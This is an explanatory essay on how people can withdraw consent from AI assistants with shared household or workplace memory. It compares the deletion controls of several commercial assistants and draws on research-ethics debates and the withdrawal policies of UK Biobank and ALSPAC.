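# Withdrawal of consent from AI assistants whose memory is shared by a household or team

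## What does a shared assistant remember about each person?

An AI assistant with persistent memory stores information from earlier conversations and uses it in later ones. Many such assistants serve one person each. Others serve a family or team through a shared memory, a single store that all members add to and draw answers from. When one member no longer wants to be in the shared memory, the company that runs the assistant, the operator, must deal with the information already stored about that person while the others keep using the assistant.

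Consider an invented household. Ana and Ben live with their daughter Cleo, who is 14, and with Ana's sister Dana. All four talk to the same assistant. Dana then withdraws her consent, which makes her the withdrawing member and the other three the remaining members. By that day the assistant holds seven items that have something to do with her:

1. Dana's message that she takes an antidepressant.
2. The profile fact that the software extracted from this message.
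3. Ben's remark that Dana has been low since losing her job.
4. An inference, from Ben's remark and Dana's calendar, that she may move out.
5. The rent agreement between Ana and Dana.
6. A nut-free meal plan for the whole household, because Dana has an allergy.
7. An evening temperature of 20 degrees, the average of four stated preferences.

If the operator deletes all seven items, Ana loses her record of the rent, and if Dana still eats with the family, the next meal plan may have nuts in it. If the operator keeps all seven, it is hard to see what Dana has withdrawn from. Any answer in between has to treat the items differently, which requires knowing how each one got into the store.

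### How a remark becomes a memory

The operator first stores the conversation containing Dana's message about the antidepressant. On a smart speaker, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a device that detects its wake word streams a recording to Amazon's cloud, where software transcribes it. A source record is whatever someone originally said, typed or uploaded, or a sensor picked up.

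Next, a language model extracts the parts of the conversation that look useful for later and writes them out, in this case something like "Dana takes an antidepressant". Products differ in how freely they do this. Claude saves individual topics during the chat, whether or not the user asks it to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's Ask Home, the assistant inside the Google Home app, saves a fact only after somebody has asked for that or confirmed it, except during set-up, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*.

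Many systems also write summaries. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older design that keeps a list of separate memories and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. The newer design makes information harder to remove. A sentence such as "money is tight and Dana is having a hard year" could draw on a dozen conversations with three people, and deleting any one of those conversations might not change the sentence.

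The software also indexes its entries so that it can find them again. A common method converts each entry into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When Ben asks what to cook on Friday, the software converts his question in the same way, ranks the stored entries by how close their numbers are to the question's, and copies the closest few into the text the model processes before answering. This is retrieval-augmented generation, which Anthropic names as the method behind Claude's search of past chats. Retrieval doesn't happen at every turn. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for stored context when doing so is likely to improve the response.

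A derived entry is anything the software makes from source records, whether an extracted fact, a summary, an inference or a learned setting. These descriptions come from the companies' help articles for customers, so the engineering details of any one product may well differ. Persistent memory is distinct from the short span over which an assistant can follow a single conversation. That span reached 15 minutes in July 2026 for Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for speakers and displays, according to Android Authority's *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances* (2026).

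Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so it can affect conversations with strangers. Storing a memory does not change the weights. If the operator deletes an entry and every copy of it, the assistant cannot use it in its next answer.

The same conversation can, however, be both saved in the assistant's memory and used to train models. Google keeps Gemini for Home activity for 18 months by default and uses it to train generative models while the Home History setting is on, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, but by default it does not train on data from business workspaces. Amazon says that after a person deletes their data, it may go on using the systems it trained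 on that data. An operator can find the profile fact about Dana in a database and erase it, but the model's weights contain no such entry.

### The seven items, sorted

| Item | Who supplied it | Whom it concerns | How it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Message about the antidepressant | Dana | Dana | Dana stated it |
| 2. Profile fact | The software, from Dana's message | Dana | Extracted from her statement |
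| 3. Remark about her mood | Ben | Dana, and to some degree Ben | Ben stated it |
| 4. "May move out" | The software, from Ben's remark and Dana's calendar | Dana, and Ana as the other party to the rent | Inferred |
| 5. Rent agreement | Ana and Dana | Ana and Dana | Both stated it |
| 6. Nut-free meal plan | The software, from Dana's allergy | All four | Generated from a known fact |
| 7. 20 degrees | The software, from four preferences | All four | Calculated |

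Items 1, 3 and 5 are source records, and the other four are derived entries. Only the message about the antidepressant is simple in every column, because Dana supplied it, about herself, in her own words. The profile fact repeats that message in wording the software generated and is stored in a different place.

Ben's remark is at least as much about Dana's health as her own message is, but Ben made it. He may have made it while asking how to help her, in a conversation that he has his own reasons to keep. The assistant inferred that Dana may move out, though nobody said so. That inference may be false, and Dana may not know that it exists.

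The rent agreement, the meal plan and the temperature are joint information: they concern two or more people and nobody can divide them without loss. Removing one person's half of the rent agreement, for example, would leave no agreement. The temperature setting of 20 is the average of four preferences, one of them Dana's, but no part of the 20 belongs to her. A search of the store for "Dana" would miss the setting because it doesn't contain her name, and might miss the meal plan too.

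Whether a real assistant would hold all seven depends a good deal on its defaults. Anthropic says Claude does not store topics such as a user's health unless the user turns that on, so the profile fact might never be stored under default settings. Ask Home requires a confirmation, which should keep a silent guess about Dana's plans out of its saved information. Microsoft, on the other hand, says its workplace assistant Copilot can infer what matters to the user from earlier conversations. Alexa+, the newest version of Amazon's voice assistant, asks people questions to learn about them. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* lists recipe searches that fit a person's dietary preferences as one use, which is roughly how a nut-free meal plan would begin.

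### People who agreed and people who did not

Consent gives someone permission they would otherwise lack, in this case to collect, store and use information about the person consenting. It means little unless that person knew roughly what they were agreeing to and could have refused.

Withdrawing consent means taking back permission, without having to show that anybody did wrong. Dana can do this and go on living in the house. She can also choose the level of withdrawal: no further contact from the assistant, no further collection of information about her, no further use of what it already holds, or erasure. The definition alone doesn't settle whether a withdrawal applies to what the operator did while it still had permission.

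People agree to some household assistants more explicitly than to others. Joining Alexa+ appears to take a deliberate step. The account owner sends invitations, up to six at a time, and an adult who accepts can create their own profile, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. Other members of the home can also choose to teach the assistant their voice, according to Amazon's *Help a Family Member Create an Alexa Voice ID*. With Gemini for Home, once somebody switches the home over, the assistant is immediately available to everyone in it, and the home cannot go back to the older Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. If Ben made that switch, Dana may have done nothing to agree to it except live there.

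Guests agree to even less, since a friend who comes to dinner can end up in the account's recordings without having addressed the assistant. Amazon acknowledges "false wakes", in which a device mistakes another word for its wake word and starts recording. When a household joins Alexa+, Amazon also turns on a mode that lets people make follow-up requests without the wake word, and it says the software will sometimes mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

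Children fall somewhere in between. Amazon requires a parent's permission before anyone uses Alexa features directed at children under 13, in line with a US children's privacy law. Cleo is past that age but too young for most of Ask Home, which Google reserves for administrators aged 18 and over. If she has a ChatGPT account linked to a parent's, OpenAI lets the parent manage supported memory controls.

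A shared assistant can store information about people who have never spoken to it. Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026) relays an example from Google in which a user saves the fact that the nanny's name is Alice and later asks when the nanny came home. Gemini may then search the camera history for a familiar face tagged "Alice". Alice need not have agreed to any of this, and if she hasn't, she has no consent to withdraw and can only object.

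Dana agreed to use the assistant and sent it the message about the antidepressant herself, so withdrawing consent for that message takes back a permission she gave. She never agreed to Ben's remark, so for that remark her withdrawal looks more like Alice's objection.

### Which assistants share a memory in late 2026

Most assistant memory still belongs to one account. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says that ChatGPT memories cannot pass between users, even in the same company workspace. Microsoft keeps each person's Copilot memories in a hidden folder in that person's mailbox. Google's Gemini chatbot gained a memory summary in November 2026. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes it as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers about a user from their conversations. Meta lets Meta AI users view and delete the details it has saved about them.

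Even a separate account can hold information about other people. Anthropic lists the people in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers. If Ben has his own Claude account, his remark about Dana could be stored there, and she would have no way to see it. A family that shares one login also shares its memory, even if that memory was designed for one person.

The home assistants are designed to share information among members of a household. Several adults can use one Alexa+ account through separate profiles, but Amazon warns that anyone using the devices may be able to access notes that one person asks Alexa to remember. Amazon recommends either that every adult upgrade their own account, or that the family choose one primary account, register all devices under it and make a profile for each person. Under the second option, one person holds the account for the whole household.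 Google says Ask Home also saves facts "about you or your household" and uses them to personalise answers for members of the home.

These systems mostly tell people apart by voice or face. Alexa's voice ID is an acoustic model of a person's voice, which Amazon builds from recordings and deletes if the system has not recognised that voice for 18 months. Some devices with cameras offer a visual ID, a numeric representation of the face. Google has Voice Match and Face Match, and treats speakers without a match differently. For example, it filters answers for guests by default, and household managers can decide whether people without a voice match may search the camera history. In a typed chat, the login identifies the person, which works only if nobody uses someone else's.

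Group chats were for a while the most obvious place for a shared memory, but OpenAI and Microsoft have given them up in ChatGPT and Copilot. ChatGPT's version let up to twenty people talk with the assistant in one conversation and kept personal memory out of it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can start or join a new one, though the old history stays available, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Microsoft began retiring Copilot's Group Chat on August 18 and does not carry the old messages forward, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

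OpenAI says that people who share a ChatGPT project work from the same files, instructions and conversation history. According to Anthropic, Claude gives each project its own memory space, and when a company shares a project with a group of staff, anyone who leaves the group loses access to it. Losing access is different from withdrawal because whatever the person put into the project is still there for the others.

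### When an employer holds the account

When one of five colleagues withdraws consent from a shared assistant and their employer holds the account, the employer is a party that the family example did not have. It pays for the assistant, sets its defaults and may have business reasons to keep what the team has told the assistant. The employer's legal obligations as account holder are a separate matter from what the software allows.

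The closest real product is Claude Tag, a version of Claude that joins channels in the workplace messaging service Slack. Anyone in a channel can give it tasks, and it remembers relevant information from the channels it is in, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026). It is still in public beta, and Anthropic keeps its own record of the work, separate from the Slack messages, according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*. Claude Tag's memory holds facts that people told it to keep and notes that it writes itself. Anthropic says that what it learns in a public channel is shared with the whole workspace, while each private channel has its own store.

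Any member of a channel can read its memory and tell Claude to change or forget an entry. According to Anthropic's documentation, administrators can view the underlying files, but only an Owner, a higher role, can edit or delete them. According to Anthropic's help centre, administrators can also edit and delete them, so the rule may be changing. Anthropic says an employer's custom retention period for chats does not apply to the memory.

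Suppose the colleague who is withdrawing consent once mentioned a medical appointment to Claude in a private message. Claude also keeps notes on one-to-one conversations, and Anthropic stores them with the workspace, not with her Claude account, so they remain if she disconnects her account. They are deleted when an Owner disconnects the entire workspace, which an employer is unlikely to do for one person.

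A team can share a conversation with Copilot without sharing a memory. Microsoft says that in a group chat in Teams, its messaging service, Copilot draws on the data of whoever asks the question, and that if an answer may refer to that person's own memory, Copilot shows it to the group only after that person has seen and approved it. The employer's administrators can still search, export and delete what Copilot remembers about each member of staff.

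Where employers can switch off memory as a whole, the setting tends to affect everyone. If the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns memory off, every member's saved memories disappear, and the same goes for the individual memories of Claude users in an organisation. Turning memory off would satisfy a colleague who wants to withdraw, but everyone else would lose their memories too.

### What "forget" and "delete" leave in place

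All of these companies offer a control with a name like "forget" or "delete", but it usually affects only one of the places where a piece of information is stored.

| Operator and product | What the user does | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, file or email |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Deletes a saved memory | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
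| Anthropic, Claude | Deletes a conversation | Memory entries that came from it |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Deletes a chat | Saved memories that came from it |
| Amazon, Alexa | Deletes recordings and transcripts | Notes, preferences, records of what Alexa did |
| Amazon, Alexa+ | Deletes an attachment | Possibly text, descriptions and summaries taken from it |
| Meta, Meta AI | Deletes a remembered detail | Recent chats, from which it may come up again |
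| Anthropic, Claude Tag | Removes Claude from a channel | The channel's memory, which returns if someone adds Claude again |

In the household example, deleting either Dana's message or the profile fact tends to leave the other in place, so a thorough user has to delete both. OpenAI tells people to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Microsoft tells people to delete the saved memory, then either switch off personalisation from chat history or go to the IT administrator. Switching that setting back on within 30 days restores the deleted memories from chat history.

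In Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic still documents, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary within 24 hours. The newer system updates faster and lets people delete single topics, so it is probably an improvement for the person who uses Claude every day. For someone in Dana's position it is a step back, because its entries remain after the conversations they came from are deleted.

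Ask Home has the opposite defect, because Google's deletion commands, such as "Forget everything you remember", clear all the saved information at once. Using one to remove what the assistant had saved about Dana would also remove the name of the family's dog.

Users also cannot be sure of seeing everything there is to delete. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Amazon may still use data to personalise answers while a deletion request is in progress, and copies that no longer point to a particular person may remain afterwards. All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their products, which are weaker evidence than a test would be.

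Suppose Dana uses every control she has. She can delete her message, and the profile fact if she finds it. Ben's remark stays in Ben's conversations. The inference about her moving out may not appear in any list she can open. She can delete the rent agreement, the meal plan and the temperature setting only if the product lets her edit what the family shares, and that would delete them for Ana, Ben and Cleo too. She will probably also want to delete her voice ID, since it is a model of her voice. But Alexa uses the voice ID to recognise her, so without it the kitchen speaker can no longer identify her as the person who withdrew.

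## Why may people withdraw consent, and does withdrawal reach the past?

Few people would deny that Dana may tell the household's assistant to stop collecting information about her. It is less clear whether she can also make the operator stop using what she told the assistant when she was happy for it to remember. Medical researchers face the same question when someone who has given a study blood, interviews or health records changes their mind. Philosophers have debated it since at least 2005.

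### From unbearable experiments to stored samples

The right to withdraw started out narrow. In 1947, the judges at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors listed conditions for experiments on human beings, which became the Nuremberg Code. Under the Code, a subject could end an experiment once continuing seemed physically or mentally impossible. By its wording, the Code gave no such right to a subject who was merely tired of the experiment or had come to dislike the researchers. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace how later bodies widened the right.

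The World Medical Association dropped the condition. Its Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964, now requires researchers to tell subjects that they can withdraw consent at any time without reprisal. Reprisal is a worry because many subjects are also patients. Somebody with cancer may fear that the doctor running the trial will treat them less well if they leave. Under US federal rules, a person who leaves must also keep any benefits to which they are otherwise entitled.

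The words "at any time" also let people withdraw after a procedure on their body had ended, when all they could still withdraw from was the use of their samples and records. In 2002 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which represents biomedical scientists, accepted that subjects could have stored material destroyed. UNESCO unanimously adopted the *International Declaration on Human Genetic Data* (2003), under which researchers should deal with both the sample and the data "in accordance with the wishes of the person" when somebody withdraws consent to the use of a sample.

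Later guidelines generally gave people less control over data already collected. Under CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Epidemiological Studies* (2009), as Melham and colleagues report, researchers must still honour a refusal of new data collection. They may choose whether to remove data they already hold, but must tell people at the outset if they don't intend to. CIOMS therefore had two sets of guidelines that differed on this point for some years, until a working group that met from 2012 to 2015 decided to merge them, according to CIOMS's *Revision process*. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei covers health databases and biobanks, which store samples and health information for many studies. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) quotes the declaration's rule that people may have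 their identifiable data withdrawn, but only from future use.

The levels of withdrawal open to Dana differ in whether they affect what she has already shared. Stopping new collection leaves her stored message about the antidepressant alone. Ending the use of that message, or erasing it, reaches back to something she shared with consent, but even this changes only what happens to the message from now on. No withdrawal undoes a use that has already taken place. If the assistant has mentioned the antidepressant to Ben, he will still know about it after she withdraws. Melham and colleagues make this point about published results. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, makes it about UK Biobank, which holds the genetic, health and lifestyle information of half a million volunteers: nobody can take a person's data out of a study that has already used it. Withdrawal is harder still when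 there are copies. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) addresses this difficulty for stem cell lines, which scientists can multiply indefinitely and send around the world.

Guidelines mostly state the right to withdraw consent without justifying it, so it is hard to tell from them alone how far back the right should reach. That depends on why people have the right, and there are four main answers.

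### Control over one's body

1. Acting on a competent person's body without that person's permission is wrong.
2. The permission must last as long as the procedure does, because anyone who carries on after the person says stop is acting without it.
3. Many research procedures act on the body.
4. So a subject may end such a procedure at any moment.

This argument is the closest to the Nuremberg Code, and most people find it convincing for the cases it covers. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) notes that societies protect bodies more strictly than property. A government may tax people or take their land, but it may not take a kidney, however much it pays.

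Once the needle is out of the arm, though, nothing more is happening to the body. The argument extends to stored data only if the data count as part of the person. The Irish Council for Bioethics took roughly that view of biometric data in 2009. Schaefer and Wertheimer reject it because, they argue, bodily integrity covers the body but not information about it. They argue that even a tissue sample stops being part of someone once it leaves the body, since people don't feel that their cut hair is still part of them.

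Passing on a fact about someone may wrong that person badly, but it seems to be a different wrong from touching them. Control over one's body therefore supports stopping only new collection, and only where that collection involves the body. Plenty of research does not involve the body, and Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, gives surveys as an example.

### Control over information about oneself

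1. People have an interest in who uses information about them, and for what.
2. Each new use affects that interest, however willingly they gave the information.
3. When people consent, they can't foresee every later use or how their own lives will change.
4. So they should be able to end the uses that are still to come.

The argument applies to stored information because of its second premise. If all that mattered were how the researcher obtained the information, consent at that moment would be enough.

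Rothstein and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and unlimited access to present and future health records. Years later, the records show a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection. The person might well refuse if asked again, but usually nobody asks. Strictly speaking, this example supports ending new collection, because the embarrassing records didn't exist when the person agreed.

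Barn gives examples of how others have used material UK Biobank already held. Insurance firms have used its data to train algorithms that predict risk. Research on genes and cognitive ability that drew on the data contributed to scores said to predict "intelligence", which companies now offer to people choosing among embryos. Barn argues that volunteers who had read about preventing and treating disease were unlikely to expect either use. Halting new questionnaires would not address a volunteer's objection to such uses, because they involve answers and samples that others already have.

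Some people do leave for this kind of reason. *If you give them your little finger* returns to focus groups held 16 years earlier with participants and former participants in a biobank. Both groups worried about new uses of their material. The former participants no longer trusted the biobank to manage such uses legitimately, while those who stayed were confident that it would protect their interests. Focus groups can't show how common such worries are, but these suggest that people outside philosophy also worry about stored material.

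Schaefer and Wertheimer accept that there may be a right to control stored data, and they mention discrimination, privacy and ownership of one's tissue as possible grounds for it. But they insist that it would be a separate right, not part of the right to leave a study. They also consider the privacy concern fairly small once researchers have removed identifying information.

Others have tried to tie the right to withdraw to the likely harm. Melham and colleagues cite Eriksson and Helgesson (2005) for the point that research on stored samples carries no risk of direct physical harm. *Following the giant's paces*, a paper on biobanks in China, reports the view that the potential harm to the person should decide how researchers respond to a request to withdraw, and that cutting the link between a sample and a name should not be the only automatic response.

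Removing the name does not meet every objection. McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, points out that someone who has finished a survey may develop moral objections to the study and not wish to be complicit in it. Anonymity does not help that person, and it would not help Dana much either. If the assistant told Ben that "someone in the house" takes an antidepressant, he would have only three other people to choose from, one of them his wife.

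Of the four justifications, control over information gives the clearest support for ending the use of what an organisation already holds. But it rests on the person's interest, and does not by itself show that this interest always outweighs other people's. Researchers have not settled the matter for donated samples. *Withdrawal from Biobank Research* (2012) identified five areas that needed more attention before anyone could say whether donors should have the right to withdraw, and *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025) still questions in its subtitle whether it is "a weak right wrapped in empty promises".

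### Protection from mistaken or pressured consent

People also agree to things they would have refused if they had understood them better. Schaefer and Wertheimer build most of their case on this. Investigators know far more about a study than subjects do, and no consent form of a tolerable length closes the gap. Even a well-informed subject can misjudge how unpleasant a study will be, because that varies so much from person to person. A research team can recruit extra people in case some drop out, but a subject can't spread the risk of a bad experience over many studies. United States law protects consumers in a similar position by giving customers who buy from a door-to-door salesman three days to cancel, and the salesman may not offer a discount for giving up that right.

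How far back this argument applies depends on what went wrong. Sometimes the consent was never valid, and Barn draws on Wertheimer's earlier work for three defects that can make it invalid: coercion, lack of competence, and deception, which can include failing to disclose something important. Suppose Ana had told Dana to join the shared assistant or lose her room. Then the operator had no real permission from Dana when it collected her message, and the case for erasing it is very strong.

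More often the consent was valid but mistaken. If a subject underestimated how tiresome the monthly visits would be, ending the visits corrects the mistake, and the researchers can keep the earlier results without making anything worse. But ending the visits doesn't help a subject who misjudged who would see the results, because those people can still see the ones already collected.

Schaefer and Wertheimer say that their justification cannot cover control of information "without considerable distortion". That conclusion seems hasty for open-ended storage. Their reasoning about uncertainty concerns burdens that a sensible person could not have anticipated, and a later use of the data can be such a burden. A right that protects people who misjudge a blood test should presumably also protect people who misjudge a database, since even those who run it don't know how the data will later be used.

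### Keeping participation voluntary

Research ethics requires that people take part voluntarily. Someone who stays only to avoid losing their medical treatment is not taking part voluntarily. So nobody may punish a subject for leaving, and the Declaration of Helsinki protects the right to withdraw "without reprisal".

Some people make the stronger claim that consent must continue throughout, as it must in sex. Schaefer and Wertheimer think this would rule out too much. A furniture maker who has agreed to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by June 1 or pay a penalty may finish the work only because of the penalty. If continual consent were a general requirement, such contracts would be illegitimate, and hardly anyone believes they are. Anyone defending the requirement for research therefore has to show why research is more like sex than like making furniture. This is easy enough to show for invasive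 procedures but harder for stored answers to a questionnaire.

Voluntariness is a fairly weak argument for extending withdrawal to past data. It rules out penalties for leaving, but keeping someone's data is a penalty only if they were entitled to have it back, and whether they were is the point in dispute. Public trust, which Schaefer and Wertheimer count among their reasons for the right to withdraw, may support erasure indirectly. Fewer people may contribute to a biobank if they believe they can never take anything back. But this is a prediction about behaviour, and it would support erasure only to the extent that people care about being able to erase their data.

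How hard it is to withdraw also depends on where the study takes place. Mollen (2023) discusses live-in laboratories, homes in which researchers test technology on the residents. When the laboratory is someone's main residence, withdrawing has bad consequences for them, so the right to withdraw is harder to use even though they still have it. Dana can withdraw without moving out, but she still lives with a kitchen speaker that everyone else talks to.

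### May an adult give up the right to leave?

The same objection applies to all four justifications. Competent adults often bind themselves, by signing leases or taking jobs, and respecting their choices seems to include holding them to some of those commitments. In *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005), Edwards argues that a competent adult who has consented to research need not keep an unconditional right to leave it. Schaefer and Wertheimer give the example of someone who agrees to help a friend move a bureau. The helper was free to refuse, but can't walk off while the two of them are carrying it down the stairs.

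Edwards later argued that each person who drops out adds to the missing data, which can bias results and lead doctors to prescribe treatments that don't work or do damage, though no single dropout harms an identifiable future patient. The argument is summarised in REF's *Limits to individual choice in health research involving human subjects*, part of the UK's national assessment of university research. Edwards also surveyed members of British research ethics committees in 2012, and the 262 who responded would, on the whole, have welcomed policies that qualified the right to withdraw.

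Chwang goes further, arguing that people may sometimes waive the right to withdraw altogether. In Chwang's central example, a researcher wants to test a drug known to be safe by having subjects take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes while a machine measures the oxygen in their blood. The drug is so expensive that the study fails if anyone removes the clip early, and the researcher can run it only if the subjects promise to stay. If they understand the promise and want to make it, Chwang sees no moral reason to stop them.

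The example rests on a dilemma for anyone who bases the right to withdraw on autonomy, a person's authority over their own life. If autonomy doesn't matter, it is unclear why people should have the right, but if it does, they should be free to trade the right away for something they want more. Chwang admits that subjects could not get the right back after waiving it, but replies that people also consent to amputations, which are also irreversible. Such a waiver also differs from selling oneself into slavery, because it gives up only a few freedoms, and only until the study ends.

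One reply is that a right people can sign away may protect nobody. Schaefer and Wertheimer compare it to the minimum wage. If workers could agree to accept less, employers would ask them to, and the law would achieve nothing. Researchers could likewise put a waiver in every consent form, and subjects can rarely negotiate the form. Chwang considers a similar worry and answers that research subjects are in a stronger position than workers, since most can live comfortably without joining a study and researchers struggle to find enough volunteers.

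Schaefer and Wertheimer end up undecided. They imagine a trial whose results are worthless unless subjects fill in questionnaires one, six and twelve months after the last treatment. Subjects pay a deposit and get it back when they finish. After the last treatment there are no further procedures or risks, and both sides want the arrangement, so the usual reasons for the right to withdraw hardly apply. McConnell, who argues that people can't give the right away, has an answer even here, which is that a subject may come to object to the study morally. Holm (2011), quoted by Melham and colleagues, describes a right that is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification". On that description, subjects would not have to justify a moral objection to anyone.

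Some limits on withdrawal are easier to defend because leaving could put other people at risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that healthy volunteers whom researchers have deliberately infected may endanger third parties if they leave while infected. Other limits depend on the burden on the participant being light. Capell, Wynia and co-authors argue that a trial may require passive follow-up of people who leave, if it tells them so before they join, according to CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021).

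Chwang's argument gives operators only limited support. It covers only cases in which researchers have explicitly told people that they will not be able to withdraw. If nobody mentioned withdrawal, Chwang assumes that subjects keep the right to it. The comparison with slavery also relies on the waiver being brief. An assistant's memory has no set end date, so a waiver covering it could last as long as the operator kept the information. Chwang's point about bargaining also assumes that people are free to decline the study, and someone whose sister's family has already installed the assistant is less free to decline it.

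### Dana's message about the antidepressant

Even for item 1, the simplest of the seven, the four justifications have different consequences.

Her right to control her body gives her no grounds for withdrawing consent here, because sending a message about a medicine involves no bodily procedure and the stored text is not part of her body. The voice ID is more closely tied to her body than anything else the assistant uses, but it is a separate record.

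Control over information is the most direct basis for her withdrawal of consent. The message names her and is about her health, and three relatives can query the store that holds it. Every answer that draws on the message is a new use, so she has a good claim that the operator should at least stop using it. There is also a reason to prefer erasure, because a household user has no way to check an operator's guarantee that nobody will ever see or restore the message. If the operator could truly guarantee that, erasing the message would add little to her privacy.

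The argument from mistaken consent depends on what Dana believed when she sent the message. If she thought that only she could retrieve it, she was mistaken about how it would be used, and ending new collection would not correct that mistake. If she knew that the others could ask about it and has simply changed her mind, the argument supports her much less, though she may still not have foreseen what living with them would be like after she lost her job.

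Consent must be voluntary, so the operator should not penalize her for withdrawing it. For instance, it should not lock her out of the heating controls because she asked the assistant to forget her medication. But this requirement doesn't determine what happens to the message.

If Chwang is right, she could have waived her claim only by agreeing to a clear statement that she would not be able to withdraw what she told the assistant. Without such a statement, she keeps whatever right she had, and as Holm describes that right, she does not have to explain to the operator or her family why she is using it.

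## What do longitudinal studies do when a participant leaves?

A longitudinal cohort study follows the same group of people for years or decades and keeps adding information about each of them. Among thousands of participants, some will always want to leave, so the people who run these studies have had to write rules for what happens to the data they already hold. These rules are often more detailed than the international guidelines.

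### UK Biobank's three levels

UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69 from around the UK. According to UK Biobank's *Information leaflet* (2010), they answered questions, gave blood, saliva and urine, and let the organisation follow their medical records for many years, even if they lost mental capacity or died. They could skip questions that made them uncomfortable, but they could not refuse access to their medical records or choose which kinds of research to allow.

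People have more choice when they leave. UK Biobank currently offers three levels of withdrawal. Each level in the table stops everything the one above it stops, and the last column shows how each would apply to Dana.

| Level | What stops | What continues | The equivalent for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Letters, calls and invitations | Research on existing data and samples; new information from health records | The assistant stops addressing her but keeps learning about her |
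| No further access | Also new information from health records | Research on existing data and samples | It stops learning about her but keeps using the seven items |
| No further use | Also new research on existing data and samples | Results of research already done | It stops using the seven items |

"No further access" is easy to misread. It means that UK Biobank loses access to the person's health records, but researchers can still use everything it has already collected. For Dana, this level would mean no further collection. "No further contact" is also weaker than it may sound, because UK Biobank stops contacting the person but still receives new entries from their medical records.

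On its website, UK Biobank promises people who choose "no further use" that it will destroy all the information and samples they provided, so someone who read only the website would reasonably expect nothing to be left. In the leaflet, UK Biobank told volunteers that it would destroy their samples but might not be able to trace every remnant sent to researchers, and that it would keep their information only for "archival audit purposes". It would also keep the signed consent form and the withdrawal as a record of what the person wanted. UK Biobank's *Privacy notice* repeats the exception for audits.

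Other British studies have similar rules. The Million Women Study also offers three ways to opt out, according to the University of Oxford's *How can I withdraw from the study?*. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* describes two, partial and full. Even after a full withdrawal, the programme keeps whatever data it must for auditing, archiving and troubleshooting.

### How many people withdraw

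About 2,000 of UK Biobank's roughly 500,000 participants have asked to withdraw fully since they joined, according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). About 10,000 have asked UK Biobank to stop contacting them but still let researchers use their data and samples. The report gives no separate figure for the "no further access" option.

The same report describes what happened when participants had a strong reason to leave. In April 2026 an anonymous tip led UK Biobank to listings on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace, that offered participants' data for sale. The data included health information but no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought any. It wrote to the roughly 425,000 participants it could still contact, and 276 had asked to withdraw by May 22. Of these, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds after hearing from staff, and the rest were undecided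 or had not yet replied. Most of those who confirmed chose "no further use".

That is about one confirmed withdrawal for every 2,700 people contacted. Earlier press reports about insurance companies using the data, one of the uses Barn objects to, led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China led to 166.

These numbers suggest that a large study can offer full withdrawal without losing most of its participants. They are weaker evidence that participants are content, because the last letters had gone out only two weeks before the May count and withdrawing would not have retrieved a copy that somebody had already exported. People who volunteer for a biobank are also probably more willing than most to share information about themselves. Dana's household did not recruit her that way, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many people in her position would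 want to leave.

### ALSPAC, where whole families take part

The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), a Bristol birth cohort also known as Children of the 90s, is closer to Dana's situation because members of the same family take part. *Withdrawal of consent policy* (Molloy, 2019) sets out rules for ALSPAC staff that took effect in May 2021.

ALSPAC staff first ask, where appropriate, whether the person would rather take a break. If not, they treat the request as one of only three kinds of withdrawal, which closely match UK Biobank's levels. Someone who just wants to skip a clinic visit or take back one blood sample doesn't have to withdraw, because ALSPAC has separate procedures for that.

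Complete withdrawal proceeds as follows:

- Within a week of the request, ALSPAC deletes all active research data about the person. This covers everything it can reach in standard storage or by searching exhaustively.
- Within eight weeks, it destroys the main stocks of the person's samples.
- It doesn't destroy samples that it has already sent out for analysis. Instead, it makes sure that nobody can link the results to other data about the same person.
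- If the person also asks it to clear the archives, it tries to do so within eight weeks, on paper as well as on computers. It does not guarantee success, but it promises not to use the person's contributions again.

Participants therefore have to know to ask separately for their data to be deleted from the archives. ALSPAC says it will delete active data, but for archived data it can only offer to try, and to leave alone whatever it fails to delete.

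ALSPAC also keeps the person's contact details, flagged to show staff that the person has withdrawn. It does this so that nobody writes to them by mistake and their information doesn't accidentally get back into the database.

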